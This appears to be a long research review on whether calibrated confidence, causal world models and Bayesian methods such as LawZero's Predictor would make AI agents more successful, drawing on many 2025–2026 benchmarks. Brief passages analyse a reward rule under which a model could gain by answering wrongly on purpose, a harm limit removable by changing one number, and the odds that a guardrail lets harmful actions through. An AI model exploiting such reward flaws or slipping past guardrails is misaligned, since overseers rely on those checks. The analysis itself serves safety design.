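Agents are also overconfident outside software tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 on simulated shopping, household tasks and copies of real websites, asking for its confidence at each step. Its expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 across three methods of asking and five sets of tasks, and it was overconfident in every combination.

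A single figure for a whole run can hide when the agent is overconfident. In the household experiment by Lin and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B underestimated its chance of completing the task by 12 percentage points over the first ten steps and overestimated it by 42 points over the last ten. This is probably because successful runs tend to finish early, so the runs still going near the limit are mostly failing, and the agent doesn't lower its estimate enough. Applying the same correction at every step wouldn't fix this, but a correction that depended on the step number could fix much of it.

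The number of steps taken predicted a run's outcome better than the agent's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.53. The stated confidence of a second open model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached only 0.29, meaning that it tended to be more confident on runs that failed. Rescaling reduced that model's calibration error to almost zero, but only by giving nearly every run the same low probability. Developers could use a step counter to stop runs that were likely to fail, without any advance in Bayesian modeling. These were small models, though, and the step counter did much less well on short question-answering tasks.

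A more capable model is not always better calibrated. On the same 300 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72% correctly and the older Qwen2.5-32B answered 66%, but Gemini's calibration error was nearly twice as large (0.25 against 0.13).

Some of the measured overconfidence may come from faulty benchmarks, since an agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used 50 airline customer-service tasks, 24 of which earlier researchers had found to contain errors. Calibration improved when they excluded the faulty tasks. But faulty tasks are unlikely to explain the results on SWE-bench Pro. For GPT-5.2-Codex's average confidence to match its success rate, 38 of its 65 recorded failures would have to have been successes.

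### What better estimates do for success

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) is the most direct test of whether fixing calibration helps. Qwen3-8B was given 1,000 factual questions and could either answer each one at once or look up information first. Looking something up made a right answer more likely but reduced the reward for it by a known factor, so the best choice depended on how likely the model was to know the answer already.

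The model's stated confidence was very poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.618. The researchers rescaled it using past results, which reduced ECE to 0.029, and gave the corrected figure to the model before it chose. Its average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293, and its accuracy from 50.1% to 51.2%. Much of this small difference could be due to chance. Even if the gain is real, removing 95% of the calibration error improved the reward by less than 4%.

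One explanation is that the original model already made tolerable choices. It tended to answer when it could produce a plausible answer and to look things up otherwise, so its choices partly reflected its knowledge even if its stated confidence didn't. Another is that the corrected confidence scores, like the originals, were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling could show that the model was usually wrong, but not which answers were wrong.

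Ding and colleagues got a much larger gain in a simpler game, where a prize is in one of three boxes and the model can check a box or guess. Telling the model the true probability for each box raised its average reward from 0.476 to 0.625, close to the best possible 0.649. But without those probabilities the model had no way to know which box was most likely to hold the prize, so the gain reflects the value of new information as well as the model's ability to use it. That is encouraging for a tool like LawZero's Predictor, if it can tell an agent things the agent doesn't know. It is weaker evidence about the value of correcting the agent's confidence in what it already knows.

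The paper's third experiment compares the benefit of explicit probabilities with that of reinforcement learning. The model had to read data files whose format it could guess from the filename, test directly or find out by running its code. Reinforcement learning alone raised its reward from 0.229 to 0.259, and adding estimates from a small predictor trained on filenames raised it to 0.268, so most of the gain came from ordinary training. However, the model trained without estimates learned to test every file before running any code, whatever the relative costs, while the model with estimates adapted to those costs. Explicit probabilities may therefore help more where costs vary widely.

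For caution to help, failure must also carry a penalty. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. They chose contracts so that each model could complete about half, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. All the models were overconfident, but their decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success.

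After seeing the results of earlier contracts, Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 accepted far fewer and earned substantially more, though they became only slightly better at telling which contracts they could complete. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and still earned about nothing. This is the best evidence that overconfidence itself can hold an agent back, though it applies to agents that can turn down work or that risk doing damage if they fail. A benchmark that scores failed attempts and refusals both as zero would show no benefit from this caution.

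Asking an agent to monitor its uncertainty can also distract it from the task. Matsnev compared three versions of an agent across five models and five sets of tasks. When the agent only reported its confidence, it succeeded 28.6% of the time. This fell to 27.8% when the agent also kept a record of its earlier confidence, and to 27.0% when it separately estimated whether the user's request was ambiguous. Each average covers at most 2,500 runs, so the fall is not much larger than chance variation. The clearest losses were for GPT-5.1 on demanding tasks, such as those on copies of real websites, where its success rate fell from 32.1% to 19.2%.

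Matsnev's explanation is that the agent spent its limited reasoning debating whether the request was clear. The extra estimate made agents better at recognizing ambiguous requests but had mixed effects on whether they completed them. GLM-4.7's success rate on partly ambiguous shopping tasks rose from 11.2% to 19.0%, while DeepSeek-v3.2's on partly ambiguous household tasks fell from 54.0% to 22.9%. Having a separate system supply the estimates might spare the agent this debate, but it would require running a second model.

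*From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that uncertainty estimates can improve performance. Its method, RUPA, scores how risky each step of an agent's run looks. It starts with the spread of the model's next-word probabilities and signs of trouble such as failed commands. It then passes risk forward from earlier steps to later ones that depend on them, giving extra weight to patterns such as repeated actions. At each decision, the agent generates several possible actions and takes the one with the lowest risk score.

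| Model | Terminal-Bench 2, random choice | With RUPA | GAIA, random choice | With RUPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 10.5% | 21.3% | 26.1% | 29.7% |
| Gemma4-31B | 12.2% | 21.3% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.9% | 20.2% | 12.7% | 24.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 22.5% | 27.0% | 28.4% | 33.9% |

Terminal-Bench 2 tests agents on command-line tasks, and GAIA tests them on research questions that require tools. RUPA's gains are far larger than any from rescaling. They come from ranking actions, since the agent would choose the same actions if every score were halved. RUPA's scores are not probabilities, and RUPA does not maintain competing explanations as a Bayesian world model would.

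These gains may overstate the benefit to frontier agents. Terminal-Bench 2 has only 89 tasks, so Qwen's improvement amounts to about ten tasks. MiniMax, the strongest of the four models to begin with, improved least there. GPT-OSS's result is also puzzling. RUPA's scores were no better than guessing at predicting which of GPT-OSS's Terminal-Bench runs would succeed (AUROC 0.50), yet choosing actions by the same scores more than doubled its success rate. Either comparing possible next actions is easier than predicting whether a whole run will succeed, or the improvement is partly luck.

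Other work also suggests that better signals are available without a Bayesian world model. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) tested agents on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A standard rescaling of the agent's word probabilities at its last step cut ECE from 0.424 to 0.139 but left AUROC at 0.61. A simple statistical model using 48 features of the whole run, such as how the agent's confidence changed from step to step, lowered ECE to 0.102 and raised AUROC to 0.71. Discrimination improved as well as calibration because the features added information that the last step lacked.

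A cruder approach is to run the agent again and check whether it does the same thing. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested this and other methods with five models on four sets of tool-use tasks. Agreement among repeated runs was often the best predictor of success, but no method was reliable across all the models and tasks. Measuring agreement required three additional runs of each task, which would take a lot of compute for work that lasts hours.

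Before each action, *CalVerT* (2026) gives an agent a calibrated confidence estimate and a score for how well the evidence supports its current answer. It reports that agents chose better actions on knowledge-intensive tasks. Because the evidence score brings in outside information, the improvement cannot all be attributed to calibration.

Together, these experiments suggest that agents would succeed more often if they could better tell which action is wrong, but they do not show that agents fail largely because their confidence is miscalibrated. To speed up agents this way, Bayesian world-model research would have to help them identify wrong actions more accurately or with less compute than simple statistics and repeated runs do.

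### Whether ordinary training is closing the gap

Calibration is improving in newer models. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from early 2024 to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each task five times and asked the agent at the end how confident it was. Many of the early models were poorly calibrated, and recent ones are noticeably better, especially Claude models. The researchers think developers may have deliberately trained for calibration.

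Discrimination has improved less consistently. It generally rose on the customer-service tasks but not on the more varied GAIA tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Barkan and colleagues had similarly found that larger and newer models were generally no better at predicting which short programming problems they could solve, although Claude models showed an upward trend. Neither study covers the models released in the second half of 2026, so the gap may have narrowed since.

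The choice of measure can make progress in calibration look faster than it is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability. Brier scores improved closely in line with ability, but a measure of calibration error similar to ECE did not. A perfectly calibrated model that gives every question the same confidence has a Brier score of 0.25 if it gets half of them right and 0.09 if it gets 90% right. The second score is better because the model answers more questions correctly, although its calibration is the same in both cases.

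The same caution applies to ForecastBench, which uses the Brier score to compare people's and models' predictions of future events. A better score shows that a model forecasts better, which may well be useful to an agent, but the improvement could come from better discrimination as easily as from better calibration.

Ordinary training does not always improve calibration. According to Lin and colleagues' survey of earlier work, large language models were already fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in 2022, and training on people's preferences could make them more overconfident. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks creates a similar problem. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, there is no penalty for a confident guess, so the training does not reward the model for reporting its doubts.

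Developers can change the reward to fix this. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and a wrong one with 10% confidence earns −0.01. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is:

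p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Some penalties for bad confidence lack this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, the model would receive "correct" plus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, on average. A wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn 0, so the model could raise its reward by answering wrongly on purpose.

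On question answering and mathematics, Damani and colleagues found that their reward greatly improved calibration without reducing accuracy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. Much as in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, the training alone did not make the model much more accurate. The new confidence figures did help when the model answered a question several times and gave more weight to its more confident answers.

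Similar training can also teach an agent when to ask for help. Matsnev cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning with a reward for appropriate certainty raised a small model's accuracy in seeking clarification from 36.5% to 65.2%. Both results favor the second premise of the negligible claim, that scaling and reinforcement learning will supply whatever calibration agents need. Developers already have the tools for this kind of training, and adding a penalty for misplaced confidence is a small change.

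But developers can compute the penalty only if they know whether the answer was right. On open-ended work they often don't know, so they must hope that good calibration carries over from checkable tasks.

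## Checking whether missing causal knowledge holds agents back

An agent with well-calibrated confidence can still act badly if it mistakes correlation for cause. Until recently, the best agents were very bad at working out how an unfamiliar environment responds to their actions, and adding an explicit world model helped them a lot. But on the best-known test, the newest models have nearly closed that gap without an explicit world model. Missing causal knowledge now seems most likely to hold agents back where outcomes are partly random and experiments take a lot of resources, though the evidence comes from small simulations.

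### Why knowledge of causes should carry over

Bengio has long argued that the mechanisms behind data tend to stay the same when the data change. In the hypothetical company's records, long reviews look harmful because managers order them mostly for risky code changes. If the managers chose by coin toss instead, bugs would turn up in 11% of the changes that had a long review and 17% of the others. A model that had learned only the old pattern would wrongly predict more bugs in the changes that had a long review.

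The records look very different, but only one mechanism has changed. The probability of any combination of risk, review and bug is a product of three factors:

P(risk, review, bug) = P(risk) × P(review | risk) × P(bug | risk, review)

The coin toss changes only the middle factor, so a model that stores the factors separately can replace that one and keep the other two. A model that stores only the overall association between reviews and bugs has to relearn that association from new records.

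Goyal and Bengio set out this argument in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2022), and proposed building such assumptions into neural networks to help the networks handle unfamiliar situations. In a 2023 essay, *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, Bengio and Edward Hu suggested separating a compact world model from a large network that reasons with it. They doubted that larger language models alone would reason reliably.

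These expectations have been only partly right. Developers did need more than scale, since they also used reinforcement learning and let models reason at length before answering. But as far as outsiders know, they did not divide their systems into a world model and a reasoner, or build causal assumptions into the network. Their models have still learned to cope with some unfamiliar environments, which those assumptions were meant to help them do.

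### What the theorems prove

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that neural networks cannot adapt to a wide enough range of new situations without knowledge of causes, whatever other useful assumptions they use.

In their theorem, the environment is a set of variables joined by causal links. An agent sees some of the variables and makes one decision. Its payoff depends on that decision and the state of the environment. Someone may change any variable, for instance by fixing its value. The agent knows what the change was but cannot retrain. If it still makes the best decision after every such change, and after random mixtures of changes, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal links and probabilities of everything that affects the payoff. The exceptions are finely balanced environments in which changing some variable never alters the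 expected payoff.

The proof looks for the point at which the agent's decision switches. In a simplified version, an agent predicts whether a code change has a bug and earns $1 if it is right. An experimenter plants a bug with probability q and otherwise leaves the change alone. If the change would have had a bug anyway with probability p, the total chance of a bug is q + (1 − q)p. The best prediction switches from "no bug" to "bug" when this reaches 50%, at:

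q = (0.5 − p) / (1 − p)

If the company orders a long review for every change, p is 11% and the right switching point is q = 43.8%. If it orders none, p is 17% and the right switching point is 39.8%. By trying different values of q, the experimenter can find where the agent switches in each case, solve for p, and so learn what effect the agent expects long reviews to have. An agent that relied on the bug rates in the company's old records (18% with a long review and just under 7% without) would switch at about 39% and 46%, respectively. It would predict wrongly whenever q fell between the right switching point and its own.

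Real agents are not perfect, so Richens and Everitt also prove an approximate version of their result. When an agent's losses from bad decisions are small, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to those losses, and the reconstruction may miss the weakest causal links. Conversely, they prove that an approximate causal model is enough to make nearly optimal decisions.

The theorem applies only to an agent that does well after interference with every relevant variable, which no real agent has been shown to do. It also covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as diagnosing a patient, while most of an agent's work does affect it. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to actions that affect the environment, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists a later paper that extends it.

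Another theorem replaces changes in the environment with a variety of goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can see the whole state of an environment with fixed rules and finitely many states, each of which is reachable from every other. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or choices between such sequences. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The choices of any such agent determine the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most:

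√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

An agent's choices can reveal a probability. Suppose an unreliable test passes 60% of the time. Before rerunning it n = 100 times, an agent must choose between two goals, getting at most r passes or getting more than r. A competent agent chooses "more than r" when r is 50 and "at most r" when r is 70. Its choice switches near r = 60, so we can infer the 60% pass rate from its choices. The error in this estimate shrinks as n grows.

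The formula gives these maximum errors, in percentage points:

| δ | n | Event with a 50% chance | Event with a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51 | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 201 | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 201 | 7.1 | 1.4 |

An agent with long goals must have a fairly accurate model of common events, even if it succeeds only half as often as it could. But its estimate of a 1% chance can be off by a percentage point or more. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions while knowing very little about rare events, and rare failures have many opportunities to occur during a long task.

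Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered model became more accurate as their agents learned to reach longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some of these goals. They also proved that an agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action needs no world model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to environments the agent cannot fully see.

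An agent needs less causal knowledge to pursue many goals in one environment than to adapt to changed environments. If two things always change together in the same step, the agent can plan well without knowing which one causes the other. It needs to know this only when someone interferes with one of them.

Both sides of the argument about speedup can use these theorems. If a competent agent must already have a world model, then ordinary training has been producing one without anyone aiming for it, and agents' ability to complete increasingly long tasks is a sign that their world models are improving. That supports the claim that the speedup is negligible. But Richens and colleagues also see their result as a reason to build agents around an explicit world model, since agents have to learn one anyway and its accuracy limits what they can do. If a Bayesian method could learn an equally good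 model from less data, it might produce better agents sooner.

The theorems establish what a capable agent must know, but not how best to teach it. Richens and Everitt point out that no amount of training can supply a causal model if the training data are compatible with several. This is less of a problem for agents than for systems that learn only from text, because reinforcement learning lets an agent act and see what happens. The theorems also don't establish whether the model should be Bayesian. They recover a single set of probabilities from the agent's choices and don't require a weighted collection of competing explanations.

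### Games with unknown rules

Some benchmarks test directly whether an agent can work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves. In the best known, ARC-AGI-3, agents play turn-based games without instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. Chollet (2026) introduced the benchmark and reported that people could solve every game, while the best AI systems in March 2026 scored below 1%.

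*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Staff at ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, examined 160 replays and the models' reasoning. In one common failure, which they named "True Local Effect, False World Model", a model saw what an action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. This is the kind of failure we would expect if missing causal knowledge holds agents back.

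The gap did not last long. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored up to 62.7% with the standard software and up to 99.9% with software that preserves more of its earlier work. With the second type of software and its highest reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

| Reasoning effort | Standard software | Software that preserves reasoning |
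|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The standard software lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The alternative keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. This better memory fixed most of Astra's remaining failures without a new method for learning causes. For Astra, at least, those failures therefore came from losing earlier conclusions.

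In one respect, Astra's approach resembles what Bengio and Hu recommended. Astra turned the games into compact sets of explicit rules, using its own shorthand to track objects and plan moves. When ARC Prize gave it a place to run code, it wrote small programs that simulated each game. In a maze with moving guards, one of these programs compared its predictions with what happened. So an explicit model of the environment was probably useful, but Astra could write one itself.

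ARC Prize concludes that Astra can efficiently build causal world models, but notes that the games are far simpler than the real world. The games have deterministic rules, and each has a fixed goal. A Bayesian model helps less in such games than in settings where chance matters, because under deterministic rules one clear counterexample rules out a hypothesis.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (Warrier et al., 2025) measures how well agents learn the rules separately from how well they win. Under its protocol, WorldTest, an agent explores without a goal or reward, then takes a test in a related environment. The benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds and 129 tasks, which involve predicting hidden parts of a scene, planning, and noticing when the rules have changed. People did better than the three frontier models tested, and extra computing helped the models in only some of the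 worlds. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that models newer than these 2025 ones might do much better.

Agents have found some invented sciences harder. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes a test by ARIA, a British research funding agency. An AI scientist called Albert explores five virtual worlds, each with about five rules that differ from those on Earth. One copy of its language model proposes hypotheses, another chooses which to test, and a third runs the experiment using three to six simulated instruments. The cycle repeats until Albert submits a theory or 24 hours pass.

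In the world devoted to causal relationships, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule and GPT-5.5 found all but one. This world includes random noise, so the result is somewhat stronger evidence than success in a deterministic game. In the chemistry world, GPT-5.5 found all five rules but Gemini found only two. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in the ecology, physics or genetics worlds.

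These scores slightly overstate the models' ability, because each is the best of three attempts and there is no penalty for adding false rules to a theory. They also date from June 2026, before the jump on ARC-AGI-3. Still, the uneven results are evidence against any single explanation of agents' failures. The same model could recover a set of causal relationships completely but miss half the rules of an imaginary ecology, perhaps because it never generated the right hypothesis.

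### Choosing which experiment to run

Agents also need to choose informative experiments, a traditional use of Bayesian statistics. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model so that differences in coding ability wouldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time.

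For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and took the best attempt on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing, meaning it would need about 43% as much to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead could be small. Each of its attempts also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

Efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If a model with no specialized Bayesian component can improve this quickly, a method that makes experiments 20% more informative would save only about 24 days, the time efficiency takes to rise by 20% at the current rate. Final scores have not accelerated in the same way, doubling only every 14.6 months. Newer models seem to reach a good result much sooner, but their final results have not improved as much.

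TasteVal is a weaker test of causal discovery than it may appear, because Opus 5.5 had presumably read a great deal about AI research. The model could often predict which change would help without having to discover how neural networks behave. The problems were also fixed in advance, so the test did not measure how well the model chooses what to study.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked at that choice. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which the researchers compared with what people in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched human communities on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This is only a rough measure of judgment, because a good proposal may look nothing like what people went on to publish. Still, the gap on concrete approaches is a reason not to treat Opus 5.5's result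 as evidence that models now surpass people at research judgment in general.

### Adding an explicit probabilistic model

The best evidence for the material claim comes from systems that combine a language model with explicit probability calculations. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) presents one that learns equations for an unknown system from a few experiments. A language model proposes candidate equations, and ordinary numerical software fits them to the data. Bayes' rule then weights each candidate by how well it fits, with a penalty for unnecessary complexity.

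The system next chooses the experiment for which the leading candidates' predictions differ most. If one equation predicts a reaction rate of 2 at high temperature and another predicts 10, measuring the rate at that temperature will probably eliminate one of them. When even the best candidate predicts badly, the system prompts the language model for new ones. This step matters because updating can only shift weight among candidates already on the list. If the right equation is missing, more data will shift more weight to the best wrong one.

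Murphy tested the system on three kinds of simulated science:

| Test | What the system had to learn | Experiments used |
|---|---|---|
| ChemBench | Equations for the speed of chemical reactions | 25 |
| GlucoseBench | How meals and insulin affect a diabetic patient's blood sugar | 6 |
| NeuronBench | How a neuron responds to electrical pulses | 10 |

In each test, the Model Discovery Agent then had to predict the results of experiments it had not seen. On average, it needed fewer experiments to reach a given accuracy than GPT-5.6 Luna did when predicting directly from the data in its prompt. It remained ahead when Luna received the same data, so its lead did not come only from choosing better experiments. It also beat specialized methods for fitting equations, but not in every case. For one reaction in the chemistry test, a rival system's equation was accurate after 15 experiments and the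 Model Discovery Agent's was not.

Some of this advantage has little to do with being Bayesian. In the chemistry test, the system predicted using only the highest-weighted equation, without averaging over the alternatives. In the neuron test, a thorough Bayesian calculation and an approximation that needed little computation both worked well. Allowing for random variation in the equations mattered far more. In one example, the average error was 0.38 for a model that did so and 7.41 for one that did not.

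Luna was also at a disadvantage because it had to predict the numbers without running any code, while the Model Discovery Agent could fit curves and run simulations. Murphy acknowledges that the two approaches did not use matched amounts of computing. A Bayesian method would have to beat a frontier agent, which could normally run a curve-fitting program. The tests show that explicit models beat a language model's direct predictions when data are scarce, but not how much of that lead would remain if the language model had the same software.

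Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, came closer to isolating the Bayesian contribution. Their system plays ARC-AGI-3 by writing a program that simulates the game, correcting the program whenever it makes a wrong prediction, and using it to plan. It also keeps notes in ordinary language about possible rules that it cannot yet express in code. A Bayesian component records what each action does to each type of object. If m effects are possible and a given effect has followed C times out of n, its estimated probability is:

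(1 + C) / (m + n)

Suppose clicking on a square changed its color in four of eight trials and did nothing in the other four. Each outcome then has an estimated probability of 0.5. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so the agent's description of the situation must be missing something, such as the color of a neighboring square. The system directs the agent towards experiments on effects that are still unexplained or seldom tested.

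With Claude Opus 4.8, OPINE-World scored 78.4% on the 25 public games, compared with 1.5% for the model alone. Removing the Bayesian component lowered the score to 58.2% and the number of games completed from 20 to 12. In several games, the reduced system kept repeating familiar actions and never discovered a mechanism it needed. Choosing actions at random did not solve this problem, which suggests that tracking uncertainty made the exploration better as well as more varied.

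This is the clearest evidence that a Bayesian component can make an agent more successful, but the reduced system kept about three quarters of the gain over Opus 4.8 alone. Most of the improvement came from writing an explicit program, checking it and planning with it. The size of the Bayesian component's contribution is uncertain because there were only 25 games.

Other developers soon did better without a comparable component. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* dates OPINE-World's entry to 1 July 2026. It shows that by the end of that month, baseline1 had scored 99.0% on the same public games, Retrodict 99.9% and Tycho 100%. All three test possible rules against what has happened in the game, and nothing in ARC Prize's descriptions indicates that they calculate probabilities. However, they may have used stronger language models. In Courtis and colleagues' comparison, baseline1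 scored only 63.7%.

### Whether stronger models still benefit

The advantage of adding an explicit model has almost certainly shrunk on ARC-AGI-3. OPINE-World added 77 percentage points to Opus 4.8's score. With software that preserves its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scores at least 96.7% on a separate, semi-private set of games, so even a very good Bayesian component could add at most 3.3 points there. The comparison is imprecise because the sets of games differ, and nobody has published a result for OPINE-World with Astra.

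The extra component could still be useful even when scores have reached their ceiling. On harder games with the same kind of rules, it might again help an agent discover a mechanism it would otherwise miss. It might also reduce the cost. OPINE-World's run cost $1,040, while Astra's best run cost about $19,000, though the games were different. Reaching the same ability for less money could speed up progress if developers spent the savings on improving agents.

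Murphy did not systematically compare language models, so it is unknown whether the Model Discovery Agent's lead would shrink or grow with a stronger one. The language model suggests explanations, and Bayesian updating cannot find one that was never suggested. The agent therefore benefits from a better language model, which should suggest the right explanation sooner. A stronger model would also do better working alone, so a useful study would test each model both alone and within the agent.

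Such a study would also need to let the unassisted model write its own statistical tools, because models already do. In another ARIA test, Albert had to find the best material among mixtures of 40 ingredients, using noisy measurements and facing a penalty for running too many experiments. Rowstron and Chadha gave Albert a programming environment, a memory of useful strategies, or both, and found surprisingly little automatic benefit.

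Gemini models often used the programming environment to write elaborate search programs, some of them Bayesian. GPT models were more likely to write short programs to check or slightly modify promising mixtures. When it could use code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average, but it ran about 159 experiments per attempt, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. Many Gemini runs also hit time or memory limits. The agents already had Bayesian methods, but some lacked the judgment to use them within a budget, and it is not obvious that research on better Bayesian methods would give them that judgment.

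Explicit probabilities help most when each experiment is slow or expensive and chance affects the result. An agent fixing software can usually rerun a test in seconds, so halving the number of experiments saves little time. An agent studying a disease may have to wait weeks for each result, so the same improvement could save months. The usual measures of agents' progress consist mostly of coding tasks, so a method of this kind could greatly help laboratory science but barely register as a speedup of frontier agents.

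It is harder to judge how often missing causal knowledge makes agents fail at ordinary long tasks, because the benchmarks above hide the rules on purpose, while an agent at work often has documentation, error messages and extensive background knowledge. To estimate the effect on frontier agents, researchers would need to review failures on real tasks and count how many the agent would have avoided if it had known what its actions would cause. ARC Prize did something similar for games when it reviewed 160 replays, but none of these studies does this for paid work or large software projects.

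## Tracing how Bayesian methods could enter agent training

The Bayesian method developers could most easily add to agent training is a loss function, the formula a model learns to minimize. It has improved reinforcement learning in small experiments. LawZero's larger idea, an agent that chooses its actions by asking the Predictor about them, is still a plan. Developers could also train language models to copy the answers of an exact Bayesian calculation. LawZero's rule against learning from consequences does not prevent any of this, because developers can use a component without following the rule.

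### Asking the Predictor which action to take

A system that only estimates probabilities becomes an agent once software uses it to evaluate possible actions and carries out the best one. In an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that such an agent is the next step in LawZero's research after the guardrail. The software would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to cause harm.

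Suppose such an agent has to get a company's payment system working again and considers three actions:

| Action | Chance of success | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the live database | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Test a repair on a copy, then install it | 0.82 | 0.005 |
| Restart the system | 0.40 | 0.001 |

With a harm limit of 0.01, the agent rules out editing the live database. It tests a repair on a copy instead, because that is more likely to succeed than a restart. Without the limit, it edits the live database, which raises the chance of success by eight percentage points. A developer could remove the limit by changing one number, so a Predictor good enough to run a safe agent would also be good enough to run an unsafe one.

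If the agent considers 20 actions at each of 50 steps, and asks about success and harm separately, it makes 20 × 50 × 2 = 2,000 calls to the Predictor. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues describe compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. Similarly comparing the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing would add one call per step, for a total of 2,050.

Using the Explainer would multiply the number of calls. If each answer averaged over eight sets of five statements, the Predictor would have to evaluate the five statements and the original question for each set, which makes 48 evaluations per answer and 98,400 for the task. The agent could save calls by first ranking the actions by how likely they are to succeed, then checking them for harm in that order until one passes. If it usually stopped at the second action, it would need about 1,100 calls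 without the Explainer, instead of about 2,000.

An ordinary agent might make only 50 calls for the same task, but it can write thousands of words of reasoning in each, while each Predictor call returns a single number. Comparing call counts therefore exaggerates the difference in compute.

Something also has to suggest the 20 actions. In principle the Predictor could write them itself by estimating the probability of each possible next word, though Bengio and colleagues have not tested this. Their design also lets the surrounding software consult an untrusted agent, so a developer could keep its existing model to suggest actions and use the Predictor only to rank them. RUPA, the risk score that raised open models' success rates, already ranks actions with little computation and without calculating probabilities of success, so the Predictor would have to rank them better than RUPA does.

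The probability that an action will lead to success is hard to estimate because it depends on what the agent does next. Suppose 30% of recorded agents succeeded after rewriting a piece of software, and the rest failed because of later mistakes. A more careful agent might succeed 80% of the time, but a Predictor that relied on those records would steer it away from the rewrite. To avoid this, the question must specify which agent will take the remaining steps, and the Predictor must forecast that agent's behavior.

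The same probabilities could help an agent decide what to find out first. The usual measure is information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty from an observation, where uncertainty is:

−Σ p log₂ p

In the failed-test example, the starting probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 amount to 0.72 bits of uncertainty. Rerunning the test leaves 0.57 bits on average, a gain of 0.15 bits. Reading a log that always reveals the cause gains all 0.72 bits, so it gives more information per minute unless it takes nearly five times as long as the rerun. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a good probabilistic predictor can estimate such information gains for scientific experiments.

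### How errors grow when an agent picks the best option

Choosing the highest of many estimates tends to select one that is too high. If 20 actions are equally good and the estimates have a typical error of five percentage points, the highest estimate will be about nine points too high on average. Similarly, the more harmful actions an agent proposes, the more likely a guardrail is to miss one. If the guardrail mistakenly passes 2% of harmful actions and the agent proposes 20 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%, assuming the mistakes are independent.

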